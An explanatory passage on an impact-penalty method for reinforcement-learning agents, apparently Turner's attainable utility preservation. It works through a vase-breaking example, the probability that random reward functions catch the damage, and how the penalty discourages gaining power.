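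(λ/n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. Suppose three final states are available while the vase is intact, and only one remains after it breaks. If each state's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of the three averages 0.75 and the remaining one averages 0.5. The average penalty for breaking the vase is therefore 0.25λ, although none of the random functions was designed to protect vases. The penalty also applies when an action increases what the agent could achieve, which discourages it from gaining power.

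Turner found that the method worked in small grid worlds and in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life. The agents completed their tasks and avoided many of the side effects that agents without the penalty caused. In the larger environments, the method needed only one randomly generated reward function.

That is surprising, because one function can easily miss a particular kind of damage. In the vase example, there is a one-in-three chance that the function rates the remaining state highest anyway, in which case breaking the vase loses no value. The chance that ten independent functions all miss the damage is 1 in 59,049.

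The designer still has to choose what the random functions assign values to. If they assigned an independent value to every sequence of commands, the robot would have as many sequences available after breaking the vase as after walking around it, so the average penalty would be the same for both.
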